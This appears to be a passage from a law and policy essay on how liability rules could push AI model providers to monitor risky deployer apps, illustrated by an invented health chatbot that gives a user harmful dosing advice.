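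The comparison with a phone company is weaker for the health chatbot because the provider's model generated the advice about the tablets, whereas a phone company carries the fraudster's words. The cyclist could argue that the fault lay in the model and that nobody had misused it, in which case Ball's safe harbour might not apply.

The harbour also may not attract the firms that most need to monitor. If certification lowers q₁ to 0.05, joining is worthwhile only if q₀ is above 0.225, and the cost of an audit raises that threshold. A provider that ignores its customers and has a q₀ of 0.1 would stay out. One that already monitors would want to join, since certification would cut its expected cost from $12,000 to $4,500 plus fees. Ball's proposal therefore depends on the liability he criticises, because a firm that faces little liability has no reason to join.

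California considered a similar plan in SB 813. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the original bill gave a complete defence against injury claims over certified AI, except for intentional misconduct. The committee warned that businesses using a certified model would have an incentive "not to examine the potential dangers", because their findings could help prove intent. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems with certified driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and owes nothing to the family of a pedestrian killed by one of the cars.

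The safe harbour would discourage monitoring too. A protected firm's chance of having to pay damages is close to zero as long as it doesn't know what its customers are doing, and monitoring them can only raise that chance. The firm will therefore monitor only if the certifier requires it and checks that it does. The committee also feared that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. Ball replies that the government could cancel a careless certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from all its clients at once. That would give clients a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but a government might hesitate to expose several large companies to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

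California gradually removed the reward. In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut. The governor signed a much weaker version in September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes audits voluntary and lets a court hearing a claim over harm from AI treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The state has until 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors. If an audit cut a monitoring provider's chance of paying from 0.8 to 0.6, monitoring would still be worthwhile only if q₀ were above 0.5.

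The dispute over the earlier versions was mostly about victims. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take good safety standards into account without depriving injured people of a claim. Ball replies that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, and that certification aims to prevent injuries. His first point is a good reason to look for a better way of paying victims, but his proposal doesn't provide one. In the chatbot case, the cyclist might still bear nearly all of the loss.

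Certification could also favour large providers, which can spread the cost of an audit over many customers. Ball wants several competing certifiers partly so that some could specialise in start-ups. The enacted California law requires officials to limit duplicate paperwork. The software trade group BSA objected that the bill set few minimum qualifications for auditors.

The RISE bill, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in 2025, offers a narrower safe harbour. It would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work, provided the developers publish certain information about their models and keep it up to date. Developers wouldn't have to monitor anyone. The bill wouldn't cover the health app, because the app has no doctor.

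### Making the provider pay what the deployer can't

Hay and Spier recommended residual liability for cases where customers can't pay for the harm they do, but it has no close counterpart in the Texas, Colorado or California laws. For discrimination claims, Colorado instead divides liability between the developer and deployer according to their share of the fault, and Mondaq notes that the developer isn't liable if the deployer used the tool for something other than its intended purpose. If a court divided the cyclist's losses by fault and put most of it on the deployer, most of the $3 million would go unpaid.

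Under residual liability, the provider would have a strong reason to monitor if monitoring didn't change its chance of paying. But monitoring creates records that help claimants. Without logs, the victims might prove what the app told its user only half the time (q₀ = 0.5). With logs, they might prove it 90% of the time (q₁ = 0.9). The provider's expected cost would then be $10,000 if it didn't monitor and $13,000 if it did, so it would choose not to monitor.

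A discount for good monitoring solves this. If the provider pays half the damages when it has monitored well, the effect is the same as reducing q₁ to 0.45, and monitoring becomes the cheaper choice. With these numbers, any discount of more than a third would work.

But the discount reduces the victim's compensation. Lawmakers could avoid this by leaving damages unchanged and fining providers that didn't monitor, much as Arlen and Kraakman suggested for companies. The fine would have to be a little over $300,000 for each $1 million of harm. That is far less than in the earlier example of their scheme, because a provider that doesn't monitor would already be paying victims half the time.

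The AI LEAD bill, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, is the closest proposal to this in Congress. It would let injured people sue AI developers under federal law over defective products. It covers the provider's own faults, not the deployer's unpaid debts, but it could make a direct claim against a provider more likely to succeed whether or not the provider monitored. On the earlier figures, the provider would choose to monitor only if that claim had more than a 62.5 per cent chance of success.

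Small deployers would object to the cost of residual liability. A provider that monitored a risky app would face $13,000 a year in monitoring and expected damages before any discount, and it would pass on as much as it could. A six-person company might not be able to pay. Hay and Spier would answer that the risk already costs this much, and that people like the cyclist currently bear that cost. A provider can also charge a health chatbot and a recipe app different prices. This is harder with a new app that has no record, so some harmless start-ups will pay too much.

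A large provider can pay a $3 million judgment more easily than a small one, so residual liability might help the biggest companies. But exempting small providers would be worse, because risky deployers would then buy from providers too poor to be worth suing. Arlen and MacLeod similarly expect firms to choose contractors who can't pay judgments.

Deployers might also switch to downloadable models, which their developers generally can't monitor. Ball warns that almost any liability for these developers would amount to strict liability, because a court could always find that not releasing the model would have been more careful. Exempting them would let deployers of risky apps avoid monitoring by switching to these models, but holding them liable may lead companies to stop publishing models that many people use safely. Lawmakers could partly solve this by applying the rule to any company that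 runs the downloaded model for the deployer, since that company can see the traffic. If the deployer runs the model on its own machines, compulsory insurance would help more than any rule about monitoring, because the cyclist could collect from the insurer whichever model the app used.

### Ordering providers to monitor

A regulator can enforce a direct duty to monitor before any accident happens, by fining providers that don't monitor. But if monitoring still raises q₁ to 0.8, a provider with a one in ten chance of being inspected each year would comply only if the fine were more than $100,000 for each app it failed to monitor. If lawmakers also stopped courts from counting monitoring against the provider, a fine of just over $30,000 per app would be enough.

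None of the new American state laws described here clearly requires a provider to review what a health app tells its users. The closest is an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An auditor could ask how a provider handles its flags, but the law is aimed at the safety of advanced systems. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that California added duties in September for developers of AI tools used in patient care. Those duties accompany new protections for the judgment of doctors and other licensed staff, but the health app employs no licensed staff.

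Williams and colleagues, who studied businesses that modify other companies' models, expect governments will need to put some duties on the original developer. They warn that such duties could make developers too restrictive. For example, a provider that risks a fine for every neglected health app might ban health apps. They also warn that a regulator may be unable to step in directly when the developer's safeguards fail.

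A more serious objection is that a provider might have to scan everyone's conversations to find the high-risk apps. Supporters of a duty could reply that deployers can declare what their apps do when they sign up, so the provider would need to watch only those in risky fields. Most businesses would answer honestly, but a deployer that meant to ignore the rules might not, so the provider would still need to scan other apps lightly. The law would have to limit what the provider could do with the results.

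### Could federal law override the states?

The Trump administration has tried to pre-empt state AI laws, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) treats this as part of the pressure behind Colorado's retreat. When the Texas governor signed his state's law in June 2025, he said in a statement filed with the Texas Legislature's text that it was unclear what federal law would eventually be. He told state agencies to protect their federal funding if Congress barred states from enforcing AI rules.

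Some of the pressure for federal law comes from people who want stricter rules. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that in September 2026 California's governor called for robust national regulation and OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. A federal law could make the rules uniform across states, but one that blocked state claims without replacing them would lower q₀ and give providers less reason to monitor.

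### The health chatbot under the two best rules

The reasonable-steps defence and residual liability are the most promising designs, because both make monitoring worthwhile for providers without the government ordering them to scan everyone. The version of residual liability below fines providers for poor monitoring instead of giving them a discount, which the cyclist would pay for.

In the invented case, the provider had twelve days between the forty flags and the woman's question to stop the app from giving her that answer. A sensible timetable might look like this:

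| Task | What the provider does | Deadline after the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Keeps the flagged conversations, the app's standing instructions and the version of the model; deletes the rest on its normal schedule | At once |
| Review | Has a trained employee read enough of the forty to see whether the app is advising on prescription drugs | Day 3 |
| Tell the deployer | Sends examples without users' names, asks which clinician reviews the answers, and warns the deployer not to rely on the provider's checks | Day 4 |
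| Act | Blocks answers about doses on this app if the deployer hasn't named a real clinician, and leaves the rest running | Day 9 |
| Follow up | Has the deployer contact users who received bad advice, tests the block, and closes the account if the deployer evades it | Day 10 onwards |

This would involve less surveillance than it might seem to. One employee would read some of the conversations that software had flagged, without needing to know who the users were. If the provider had agreed to store nothing, the deployer could keep the flagged conversations and let the provider's reviewer inspect them. The provider couldn't safely leave the review to the deployer, because the deployer's own product is the problem.

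The six-person company would have to pay a clinician or stop advising on doses. That would be a burden, but the provider's terms already required professional review, and the company could keep offering general health information in the meantime.

Under the reasonable-steps defence, a provider that never opened the flags would probably owe the cyclist whatever the deployer couldn't pay, about $2.85 million. A provider that followed the timetable would probably owe nothing, even if the deployer had invented a clinician and the woman had received the same answer. Sending the email and not following up shouldn't be enough, because the provider could block the answers itself. A court should ask why it didn't.

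Under residual liability, the cyclist would receive the full $3 million in either case. Monitoring would affect only the provider's fine, which would be 30 per cent of the provider's share, or about $855,000. A token programme would also be worth less to the provider, because fooling the court would save it $855,000 instead of $2.85 million.

The drawback is that a careful provider would still pay $2.85 million when a deployer deceived it. The provider might then refuse to serve small health companies unless they carried insurance. Under the reasonable-steps defence it could keep serving them, but people like the cyclist would bear more of the risk.
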